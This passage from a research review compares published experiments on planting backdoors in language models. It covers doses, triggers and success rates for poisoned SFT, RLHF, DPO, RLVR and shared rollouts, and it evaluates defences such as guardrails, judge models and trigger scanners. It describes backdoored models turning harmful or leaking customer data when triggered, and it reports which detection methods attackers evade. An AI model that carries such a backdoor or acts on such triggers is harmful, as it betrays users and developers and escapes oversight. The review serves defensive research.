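Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for RLHF. They compared two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate with one pass at 5%. At 3%, about 1,276 of their 42,500 prompts contained the trigger, so two passes exposed the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with about 2,130 in one pass at 5%. The policy trained at 5% had the stronger backdoor despite fewer exposures, which they took as a sign that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen.

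That inference is weak because the two runs also used different reward models. The 3% reward model was trained on fewer poisoned labels and was less corrupted, and the second pass of PPO repeated the same prompts without changing the reward model. The same outcome would be expected if only the number of poisoned labels mattered, since the stronger backdoor came from the run with more of them.

Rando and Tramèr also kept the dataset the same size, so raising the poisoning rate always raised the number of poisoned labels. Their 5% threshold is equally a threshold of about 2,130 labels. With a dataset of a million labels, an attacker would need to poison 50,000 if the share decides, but only about 2,130 if the number does.

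### The doses side by side

The table puts these results next to doses from earlier attacks. The last column marks what prevents a direct comparison of the results.

| Where the poison entered | Number | Share | Model size | Result | Why it is not directly comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | 0.6–13B | Gibberish at every size | Perplexity, not a success rate |
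| Pretraining documents, Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 4B | 1.4% | One hit in 32 tries counts; later clean training; single run |
| Pretraining documents, Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4B | 20.0% | As above |
| SFT examples, Souly and colleagues | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Over 80% | Harmless language switch |
| SFT examples, Pallakonda and colleagues | About 1,000 | 24–56% | 4B | At least 90% in many runs | One fixed command |
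| Preference labels for RLHF, Rando and Tramèr | About 2,130 | 5% | 7B and 13B | Universal jailbreak backdoor | Average harm score, not a success rate |
| Preference labels for DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues | About 2,250 | 3% | 7–8B | Effective backdoor | Paraphrased trigger; no reward model |
| RLVR prompts, Guo and colleagues | 200 | 1.5–2.4%, or 100% | 3–14B | 58.9–76.9% | One hit in eight tries counts |
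| Shared rollouts, Blagoev and colleagues | 3,840 in 40 iterations | 25% | 1.5B | Nearly 100% | Always-on phrase, not a backdoor |
| Game steps, Kiourti and colleagues | 20,000 | 0.025% | Not a language model | 99–100% | Attacker sets the reward |

The poisoned share ranges from under 0.001% to the whole dataset, and the number of poisoned samples from 50 to half a million, so neither has a universal threshold. What counts as a sample also differs. One RLVR prompt yields eight scored rollouts on each of five passes, so 200 prompts produce 8,000 rollouts. A preference label, by contrast, affects the policy only through the reward model.

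The attacks on RLHF and DPO needed almost the same number of poisoned pairs, even though those pairs made up different shares of the data, as we would expect if success depended on the number. But both studies tried only a few poisoning rates and used different triggers and training methods, so the match may well be a coincidence.

### A possible explanation

The studies might disagree because clean data acts on the poison differently in each method. This conjecture fits the results above, but none of the studies tested it.

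Adding clean samples does not by itself cancel the updates from poisoned ones. It matters only if the clean updates also make the planted behavior less likely. Let $p$ be the probability of the behavior on triggered prompts, and suppose it is small. Under GRPO, each poisoned prompt raises $p$ by roughly $ap^2$, by the earlier arithmetic for rare successes. Suppose each clean prompt lowers it by $bp$ as a side effect. One pass through $k$ poisoned and $m$ clean prompts then changes $p$ by about

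$$\Delta p \approx k\,a\,p^2 - m\,b\,p$$

If $b$ is zero, the clean data has no effect and only the number of poisoned prompts matters. If $b$ is positive, the behavior grows only when $k/m$ exceeds a minimum share, $b/(ap)$. This minimum is lower for a behavior the model already shows more often.

GRPO probably keeps $b$ small when the clean tasks are unrelated to the backdoor, because adding a million other math problems would not change the advantages within a poisoned prompt's own group. This fits the result Guo and colleagues reported.

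The share of poisoned samples could matter in RLHF because the reward model fits clean and poisoned labels with a single scoring function. If the model ignored the trigger, the clean majority would outweigh the poisoned labels, so the result would depend on their share. If it separated triggered prompts completely from the rest, only the poisoned labels would affect how it scored them. Those labels all agree, so how well the model learned them would depend on their number. A real reward model falls between these cases. What it learns from clean labels about harmful responses carries over to triggered prompts and can weaken the reward for the planted behavior.

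There is less reason to expect the share of poisoned samples to matter in the PPO stage. PPO's theoretical best solution for a prompt doesn't depend on how many other prompts the developer used, and the KL penalty applies to triggered prompts regardless of how much clean data there is. Any effect of share would have to come through the reward model or from training that stops well before the best solution.

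When participants share rollouts and split each group among themselves, honest and poisoned rollouts compete directly, so the poisoned share of the group matters rather than the share of the whole dataset. Honest participants reduce the attacker's advantage by adding correct rollouts for the same prompt, but adding rollouts for other prompts doesn't change it.

This conjecture is weakest for the reward model, which learns from fixed examples much as a model in SFT does. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data barely affects whether poisoning works in SFT. If the same is true of preference labels, the number of poisoned samples would decide whether poisoning works in RLHF too, and the 5% threshold would hold only for a dataset of that size.

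### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would hold the number of poisoned samples fixed and increase the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did, but with several training methods on the same model. Researchers could mix each of 200, 1,000 and 5,000 poisoned samples with 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clean ones, then train on each mixture with SFT, DPO, PPO with a reward model, and GRPO. The trigger and target, such as compliance with harmful requests, would stay the same. For a given method, the results would fall on one curve when plotted against the number of poisoned samples if number decides, or against the poisoning rate if share decides.

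The clean data should come in two kinds, since existing studies mostly added data unrelated to the backdoor. One series would add ordinary tasks, and the other would add harmful requests for which training favors a refusal. If the conjecture above is right, the ordinary tasks should hardly affect a GRPO backdoor, while the harmful requests might.

For PPO, researchers would also have to vary the poisoned labels and the triggered training prompts separately. A constant learning rate would make the comparison fairer. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate to zero over fine-tuning, poison at the end of training had little effect, so researchers could mistake an effect of the poison's timing for an effect of its share.

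Each setting would need several runs, because identical setups in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues produced very different results. The researchers should count individual responses, with and without the trigger, and report how often the model complied with triggered requests before training. Without that starting rate, readers couldn't tell whether an attack at a low dose failed because clean data diluted the poison or because the policy never produced a harmful response to reward.

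## Whether reinforcement learning plants backdoors better than supervised training

Nobody has published an experiment on that scale, but several smaller studies have compared training methods. They suggest that supervised training needs fewer poisoned samples to plant a backdoor, while reinforcement learning produces backdoors that work on a wider range of requests. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. This section counts DPO as a supervised method because it trains on fixed responses.

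### Fifty examples against two hundred prompts

In the most direct comparison, Guo and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors in Qwen2.5-3B using SFT, RLHF and RLVR. For SFT, they added a trigger word to harmful requests and trained the model to imitate harmful answers. For RLHF, they copied Rando and Tramèr's attack. For RLVR, they used their own attack, whose trigger is a long instruction. They trained only on the poisoned samples.

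They tested the SFT and RLVR models on harmful requests like those in training ("in-distribution") and on two benchmarks of harmful agent tasks and risky code ("out-of-distribution"):

| Model | Poisoned samples | Attack success, in-distribution | Attack success, out-of-distribution | Safety score, no trigger | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 13.9% | 21.7% | 33.6 | 45.6 |
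| SFT | 50 | 67.4% | 27.4% | 29.3 | 44.5 |
| SFT | 100 | 76.6% | 32.8% | 27.6 | 43.2 |
| SFT | 200 | 78.8% | 38.9% | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| RLVR | 200 | 68.9% | 81.9% | 32.1 | 45.5 |

On in-distribution requests, 50 SFT examples did about as well as 200 RLVR prompts. The true difference in how much poisoned data each method needs is probably larger, because Guo and colleagues picked the SFT examples at random but screened the RLVR prompts carefully. The RLVR attack nearly failed without the main screening step. It makes sense that SFT needs less data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to produce harmful answers.

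Differences of a few points in this table mean little. Guo and colleagues report 68.9% here but 73.5% elsewhere for the same model trained only on the poisoned math prompts.

They found RLHF the least effective of the three methods, but it is unclear how many labels they poisoned. They describe poisoning 5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which would be about 2,100 labels, but they plot results for 50, 100 and 200 samples. If the smaller numbers are right, the attack used fewer labels than the smallest amount Rando and Tramèr tried, so it is unsurprising that it barely changed the policy.

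SFT also did more visible damage. With 200 examples, it lowered the safety score on prompts without the trigger by 8.1 points and general performance by 2.9 points, while RLVR lowered them by 1.5 and 0.1 points. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage of RLVR because a developer would be more likely to notice the damage from SFT. But the SFT training data contained no ordinary requests with ordinary answers. In the SilentCall experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean data confines an SFT backdoor to its trigger, so this comparison probably overstates how noticeable SFT's damage would be with a normal training set.

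### Whether half a percent is enough for DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that an attack on DPO needs to poison only 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for PPO. They used the same Anthropic dataset and basic attack as Rando and Tramèr. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families and tested them on 200 prompts.

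The experiments compared randomly chosen samples with samples chosen for their likely influence on training. To choose by influence, the attacker must first train a copy of the model on the clean data. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of responses to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. The reward gap is how much the trigger changed the score from a clean reward model, and a larger gap means a stronger backdoor.

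| Poisoning rate | GPT-4 rating, random samples | GPT-4 rating, selected samples | Reward gap, random samples | Reward gap, selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

The 0.5% figure holds only for selected samples. With random samples, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and the backdoor first appeared at 4%. Selected samples also needed several passes over the data, as the reward gap at 0.5% was only 0.78 after two. On Mistral, the backdoor was still weak at 0.5% after five passes, with a reward gap of 1.62 compared with 4.57 at 1%.

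The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned random samples and trained for one pass. They put the threshold at 5%, slightly above the 4% that Pathmanathan and colleagues quote. The closest match in the DPO study is random poisoning with two passes, the fewest reported. In that setting, the reward gap was 0.41 at 4% and 2.12 at 5%, so the backdoor emerged at about the same poisoning rate as under PPO. With two passes of PPO, Rando and Tramèr's attack worked even at 3%. The studies differ in too many settings to show that PPO is easier to poison, but their results don't suggest that DPO is easier when the attacker chooses samples at random.

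An attacker who can choose which samples to poison may do better against DPO than against PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that a similar selection didn't make Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO more efficient, and they suspect that PPO's two stages protect it. Selection did sometimes help the attack on the first stage, reward model training. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments at a 3% poisoning rate, selected samples lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random samples. At 0.5%, however, selected samples did worse than random ones.

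The attacker also needs to know which model the developer will train, because the most influential samples differ between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied $\beta$, DPO's counterpart to the weight of PPO's KL penalty, and found that lower values made the backdoor stronger. Rando and Tramèr did not report this test for PPO, but the DPO result is evidence that a KL constraint can weaken the effect of poisoned preference data.

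Without a trigger, the same attack needed far more poisoned data. Even with selected samples, it took 25% of the data to match the effect of random flips on 50%. RankPoison showed the opposite for long answers, which were easier to plant without a trigger than with one. The difference may arise because most of the clean labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data reward safe answers, so they directly counteract an attack that makes the model harmful on every prompt but don't counteract long answers in the same way.

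### Doses and triggers in PoisonBench

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. In one attack, the trigger makes the model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. In another, it makes the model's answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. The SFT data was clean, but 3% of the preference pairs (about 4,800) were poisoned for the first attack and 5% (about 3,100) for the second.

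They varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency $f$ of the planted name rose in a straight line with the rate. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, the fit was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

with $r$ and $f$ written as fractions. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their formula suggests otherwise. With natural logarithms, it gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. The small doses do almost nothing, and each further percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four.

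The fit can't hold at high poisoning rates either, because three of the six fitted lines give frequencies above 100% at a rate of 5%. The formula therefore only roughly describes the middle of the range, where there is no sign of a sharp threshold. The dataset's size was fixed, so the experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data mattered.

The share of poisoned data mattered less than the choice of model or trigger. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average success of the name attack ranged from 0.7% on Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% on Qwen-1.5-14B. With Llama-3-8B and Tesla, changing only the trigger moved the attack success rate from 5% to 97%. Across DPO and four related methods, the average loss of helpfulness and harmlessness ranged only from 22.7 to 30.0 points. Fu and colleagues did not test PPO, but their results show that comparisons between training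 methods can mislead when the models or triggers also differ.

### How far the backdoor spreads

Rando and Tramèr included a control that most later studies lack. They trained the 7B model by SFT alone on the same datasets that had produced a backdoor under PPO, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. SFT did not produce a universal backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. They conclude that PPO made the backdoor generalize.

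This is the best-matched comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised training, because the model, data, trigger and target were the same. The PPO policies had also been through SFT on poisoned data, so comparing them with the SFT control isolates the effect of PPO. But the SFT model learned to imitate the less safe of two existing responses, and in many pairs that response may not have been very harmful. A reward model can learn from the same pairs that more harmful answers are better, and PPO can then train the policy to give answers more harmful than any in the data.

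The SFT models may also have been fairly harmful even without the trigger, in which case the trigger would make less of a difference to their average scores. Rando and Tramèr report that PPO with a clean reward model made responses much safer than SFT alone.

Guo and colleagues' SFT results support the first explanation. Their poisoned examples contained plainly harmful answers, and the backdoor succeeded on 67% to 79% of in-distribution requests. Those requests apparently came from the benchmarks they had kept separate from their training requests. If so, SFT can produce a backdoor that works on unseen harmful requests, and Rando and Tramèr's control shows only that SFT on their particular data did not produce one.

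The gap between SFT and RLVR appeared on the agent tasks and risky code. With 200 samples each, SFT raised harmful behavior by 17 percentage points over the original model, while RLVR raised it by 60. Guo and colleagues argue that SFT makes the model memorize particular prompt-response pairs, whereas RLVR strengthens many kinds of harmful behavior the model already has.

The triggers could also explain the gap. A single-word trigger has no meaning to the model before training, but RLVR's trigger is a long instruction on how to handle whatever request follows. That instruction weakly jailbreaks even an unpoisoned model on ordinary harmful requests. Guo and colleagues do not report its effect on unpoisoned models for the agent and code benchmarks, where it might be larger. RLVR's success rate was higher on these benchmarks than on the in-distribution requests, which suggests the two sets of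 tests differ in more than their distance from the training data. An SFT run with the same long trigger would help separate the effects of the training method and the trigger.

Triggers that were absent from training can also activate a backdoor, and PoisonBench shows that this doesn't require reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues added the years 2024 and 2025 to poisoned prompts and 2022 and 2023 to clean ones, then trained with DPO. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the two clean years and 27 for the two poisoned ones. For years not used in training, the score stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021 but fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. The model had evidently learned something like a boundary between earlier and later years. Version numbers gave a similar result.

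Paraphrases of a fixed trigger worked less well. The original trigger lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19. The clean data included other years as a contrast to the poisoned ones, which may have helped the model learn the more general rule. Fu and colleagues did not run the same test with SFT or PPO, so the results don't show which method spreads a backdoor to new triggers most easily.

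Writing answers into the training data can also spread a behavior further than rewarding them. In the LLM Hypnosis experiments by Hilel and colleagues, false answers carried over to plain questions far more often when the researchers wrote the answers into the data than when they upvoted them. The experiments mainly used KTO, so they are not direct evidence against PPO or GRPO.

### When the attacker runs the whole training

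The strongest reported backdoor comes from *bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The attacker has the model's weights, trains the model with a modified version of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and then distributes it or sells access to it. During training, the model responds to each harmful request with and without the trigger added, and the attacker rewards harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones when it is absent.

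They trained on 1,000 requests from Anthropic's data and tested on five other datasets. For comparison, they attacked Llama-2-7B with an SFT method based on *Sleeper Agents* and with Rando and Tramèr's poisoned RLHF. Two classifiers judged the responses. The table averages each one's attack success rates over the five datasets:

| Method | Llama Guard, trigger | Llama Guard, no trigger | Second classifier, trigger | Second classifier, no trigger |
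|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.3% | 47.4% | 62.9% | 37.8% |
| Poisoned RLHF | 74.7% | 58.4% | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| bi-GRPO | 99.4% | 3.3% | 92.2% | 7.1% |

Bi-GRPO's training reward came from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that was also one of the two classifiers used in the test. According to the other classifier, bi-GRPO was hardly better than poisoned RLHF when the trigger was present. Its clear advantage was that the model stayed safe without the trigger. GPT-4 and human judges also found bi-GRPO's harmful answers the most useful in at least 75% of comparisons, while poisoned RLHF often gave one-word answers.

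These results show how good a backdoor an attacker can make when they control the reward, the prompts and the length of training, but not how much poisoned data it would take to corrupt an honest developer's training. Half of the prompts in bi-GRPO contain the trigger, and the attacker also chooses the other half to hide the backdoor, so a poisoning rate has no useful meaning here. This attacker is more like the ones in *BadGPT* or *TrojDRL* than like an annotator or a dataset publisher.

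Ji and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can make a backdoor with a short trigger work across many categories of harm. When they trained only on requests about nonviolent crime, the attack success rate exceeded 96% in nearly all of ten categories. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's backdoor for murder had limited effect on other topics. Ji and colleagues did not report the same test for SFT, so their result doesn't establish that an SFT backdoor would have spread less.

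### Rankings that change between laboratories

Guo and colleagues ranked SFT above RLHF, while Ji and colleagues got the opposite result. Neither ranking is reliable, because both groups were testing a new attack and had more reason to tune it than the attacks they compared it with. Ji and colleagues' version of poisoned RLHF gave harmful responses more than half the time without the trigger, whereas Rando and Tramèr's own policies stayed safe without it, at least by their average score. According to both classifiers, the SFT baseline also gave harmful responses more than a third of the time without the trigger, even though Souly and colleagues had shown that SFT can teach a model to refuse unless the trigger is present.

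There is strong evidence that SFT needs fewer poisoned examples than reinforcement learning when the attacker can write the SFT responses. Guo and colleagues' result with 50 poisoned examples is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, where about 20 were enough for a 50% success rate. This advantage doesn't extend to DPO with randomly chosen samples, which needed about as much poison as PPO. It also doesn't help an attacker who can publish RLVR prompts but cannot write SFT answers.

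The evidence that reinforcement learning spreads a backdoor further is weaker. Rando and Tramèr's control supports the claim for preference data, where PPO produced a universal backdoor and imitation of the preferred responses did not. Guo and colleagues' much larger gap between RLVR and SFT may be due in large part to the trigger. Neither study compared SFT on well-written harmful answers with reinforcement learning under the same trigger. A developer would need that comparison to decide which data to guard more closely.

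## Whether a trainer can detect or stop the poisoning

A developer can first try to catch the poison by screening the data before training starts. This is difficult for preference labels because safety data is full of harmful requests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how honest annotators write prompts meant to draw out harmful behavior, then mark the most harmless response as the best. A filter that removed harmful prompts would catch the poisoned samples but also remove the data that safety training needs.

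A developer could instead check every label against a trusted reward model's predictions and discard those that don't match. Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B reward model correctly predicted about 73% of held-out labels. At that accuracy, with 5% of 42,500 labels poisoned at random, the check would discard about 1,550 of the 2,125 poisoned labels, along with 10,900 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall to 1.9%, too low to backdoor the policy in their experiments. But about 575 poisoned labels would remain, more than twice the 212 that were enough to corrupt the reward model. This estimate assumes that the developer already has a clean reward model.

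Prompts for verifiable rewards should be easier to screen, since a set of math problems shouldn't contain harmful requests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect than a short one, even when an attacker varies its style. However, they tested defenses only on the finished model, so we don't know how many of the 200 prompts a screen would catch.

### Guardrail models on poisoned agent data

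There are measured detection rates for agent trajectories. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe content, over their web-browsing and customer-service data, both the trajectories that the attacker had edited directly and those poisoned through the environment. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, followed by the share of clean samples wrongly flagged:

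| Guardrail model | Web, edited data | Web, poisoned environment | Customer service, edited data | Customer service, poisoned environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

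Only AprielGuard's result on the poisoned web environment is useful. AprielGuard would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples in the data. In the experiments with edited data, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that produced any successful attacks, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%, so the remaining 380 or so might or might not have been enough to produce a strong backdoor.

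Filtering can increase the poisoned share of the data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean customer-service data because it reacts to addresses and card numbers, which such conversations normally contain. Deleting everything it flagged would have left 158 of the 200 samples poisoned through the environment and about 1,900 of the 3,800 clean ones, raising the poisoned share from 5% to nearly 8%.

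Boisvert and colleagues argue that guardrails fail because they judge inputs and outputs in isolation. An agent that sends a customer's details to a server may be doing its job or stealing data, depending on what the customer asked for. They planted their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, but a developer who trains agents by reinforcement learning in outside environments would face the same problem of judging an action without its context.

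### Checking rollouts during training

Once training starts, the usual measurements give little sign of the poisoning. In Guo and colleagues' runs, the overall reward and the randomness of the policy's outputs changed in much the same way with and without the poison. The spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts did change, but a developer would have to know which prompts were poisoned to check for this.

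Blagoev and colleagues considered two simple defenses for training with shared rollouts. One, borrowed from federated learning (in which many participants train a joint model), discards contributions with unusual rewards. But a poisoned rollout earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest correct answer. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, the filter would also discard the honest correct answers the model most needs to learn from.

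The other defense is a KL penalty, which barely slowed their phrase attack. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, whether toward correct reasoning or toward the planted phrase, so a penalty strong enough to block the phrase would also block much of the useful learning.

They had more success with a probability check. It works when all participants hold the same model and sample each token from the model's 50 most likely choices. The recipient runs the model once over each incoming rollout and rejects the rollout if any token falls outside the top 50. An honest rollout should pass unless small numerical differences between machines push a token out of the top 50.

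The check stopped the inserted phrase and the unwanted code library, but not the false sum or the needlessly long responses. It probably missed the false sum because the model already ranked the wrong digit among its 50 most likely choices, and the long responses because the model itself had written them. The check is also unsuitable for a swarm like SAPO, where participants train different models, because each node would need a copy of every sender's model.

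### What a judge model adds

A judge model checks the content of a rollout, so it works even when participants have different models. Blagoev and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether each solution was correct and free of irrelevant or malicious material. Rollouts that the judge rejected received zero reward.

They compared several versions of the judge on 100 rollouts from each of two attacks and on correct solutions from the grade-school math dataset. The table shows the share that each version accepted:

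| Judge | False sum | Inserted phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reasons before deciding | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14B, gives only a verdict | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, reasons before deciding | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, reasons before deciding | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14B judge was far better at catching the phrase when it reasoned before giving its verdict, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. Wrongly rejecting a solution does more harm than leaving it out, because the rejected solution can get a negative advantage that makes correct reasoning less likely.

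The trade-off can still be worthwhile. Suppose a quarter of all rollouts are poisoned, each containing the phrase and a correct answer, and 40% of the rest are correct. Without a judge, poisoned rollouts make up 45% of rewarded rollouts. At the acceptance rates above, the 14B judge lowers this share to about 4% if it reasons first, but only to 43% if it doesn't.

The 32B judge caught false sums slightly more often than the 14B judge but accepted ten times as many rollouts with the phrase, often without mentioning in its reasoning that the phrase was irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore the text around it. They used one prompt for all three sizes, so a different prompt might change the ranking.

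During training, the 14B judge completely stopped the honest models from learning the phrase and the code library. The models learned the false sum for the first 50 iterations and then unlearned it. The judge did not stop the long responses, so Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task.

They also tried having each model judge incoming rollouts, but this failed. Early in training, the models wrote too incoherently to give a verdict. Later, they accepted every rollout, because training rewarded them for solving problems and never for judging correctly.

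None of these attacks was designed to evade a defense. Blagoev and colleagues leave for future work the case where an attacker knows about the judge or the probability check, so the success of both defenses is a best case.

A judge could also help against poisoned prompts in RLVR. In Guo and colleagues' attack, the policy writes harmful text on the developer's machines during training, so the developer could check that text with a harm classifier. Giving harmful rollouts zero reward would remove the incentive that drives the attack. None of the four defenses that Guo and colleagues tested works this way.

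### Proof of which model wrote a rollout

Blagoev and colleagues also suggest reproducible generation, which they did not implement. If every participant has the same model, uses a public random seed and runs software that gives identical results on every machine, anyone can regenerate a rollout and compare it with the submitted one. The comparison would stop even the attacks that passed the probability check. It would catch the false sum because the model would not have produced exactly that text, and the long responses because the attacker could no longer choose among many samples.

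INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC, which takes less compute than exact regeneration. A volunteer's machine submits a compact record of the model's internal activations along with the text, and a verifier recomputes the activations to check that they match. Unlike exact regeneration, TOPLOC tolerates small numerical differences between machines. It is meant to show that the volunteer ran the stated model and not a smaller or altered one.

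These proofs protect against dishonest participants but not against a poisoned dataset, because neither method shows that the prompt, the reference answer or the reward was clean. In Guo and colleagues' attack, the developer's own model generates every rollout, including the harmful ones, so all of them would pass.

### Why ordinary evaluations miss a backdoor

A developer's standard tests measure how well the finished model performs and how safely it behaves on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones on both kinds of test.

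A backdoored model can even look like an improvement. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent completed 22.6% of its tasks before training and 43.8% after SFT on data poisoned through the environment. Their web agent improved from 0.6% to 16.3%. Most of the data was clean and taught the agents useful skills, so a developer who compared each agent's scores before and after training would have had good reason to deploy it.

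Two guardrail models that monitored the deployed agents did little to stop the attack. The attack on the customer-service agent still worked every time with either one in place. On the web agent, one guardrail lowered the attack's success rate from 91.7% to 84.6%, and the other made no clear difference.

### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger. Brute force is difficult because LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ strings of five tokens. In 2024, Rando, Tramèr and several colleagues held a contest to see how much better researchers could do.

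The organizers of a competition to find backdoors used RLHF to poison five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger. Participants received the models, most of the dataset and a clean reward model that scored how safe a response was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

Rando and colleagues added up the average scores for the five models, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the true triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, or 91% of the drop caused by the true triggers. The next two reached −29.7 (84%) and −20.4 (65%). The second-placed entry contained one of the true triggers exactly and another with only its last character missing. Five entries had almost no effect or produced only a small part of the drop.

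The two best methods relied on comparing several models trained from the same base on different poisoned data. Rando and colleagues think a developer is unlikely to have such a set of models. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and the contestants could look for tokens whose embeddings differed most between the five models. For four of the models, the winning team cut the list of candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62.

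The third-placed method searched for strings that made known harmful answers more likely, without using this comparison. It found effective strings for four of the five models. The harmful answers came from another poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released.

The contest was also easier than a real search. The organizers poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor first appeared, to make the backdoors strong. A month before the deadline, they announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Above all, contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a developer has to find out whether there is one. The contest did not test how often these methods would raise a false alarm on a clean model. On one of the poisoned models, random strings alone lowered the average score from 2.8 to −0.5.

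A search can succeed without recovering the original trigger. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful responses in backdoored models. These additional triggers give a developer more chances to discover a backdoor, but removing the response to one may leave others that work.

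### Recovering a trigger from what the model has memorized

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without sibling models or prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. It has the model generate text freely, since the model may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens.

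*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. It also notes that the scanner offers no guarantee and mainly suits fixed triggers, so the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of this limit. It studies a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step, on a single model.

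Reinforcement learning may leave less for such a scanner to find. PPO and GRPO update the policy on its responses, while the trigger is usually in the prompt, so training is less likely to make the policy memorize it. Backdoors planted through poisoned prompts or preference labels would be a useful test of the method.

### Suppressing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Other defenses are meant to make a model safe without identifying the trigger. Guo and colleagues tested four of them. RPO and Self-Reminder add protective text to the prompt. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model and replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text. CROW briefly fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer.

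The table gives attack success on Qwen2.5-3B, with 200 poisoned samples for each training method:

| Model | No defense | RPO | Self-Reminder | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.9% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| SFT backdoor | 78.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| RLVR backdoor | 68.9% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

The four defenses lowered the RLVR backdoor's attack success by about 10 percentage points on average. CleanGen and CROW, the two designed to counter backdoors, worked far better on the SFT backdoor. The exact reductions are uncertain because the defended results come from a single benchmark, HarmBench, while the undefended ones apparently come from a broader set of requests. However, the gap between the SFT and RLVR results under CleanGen and CROW is too large to be explained by this difference in test requests.

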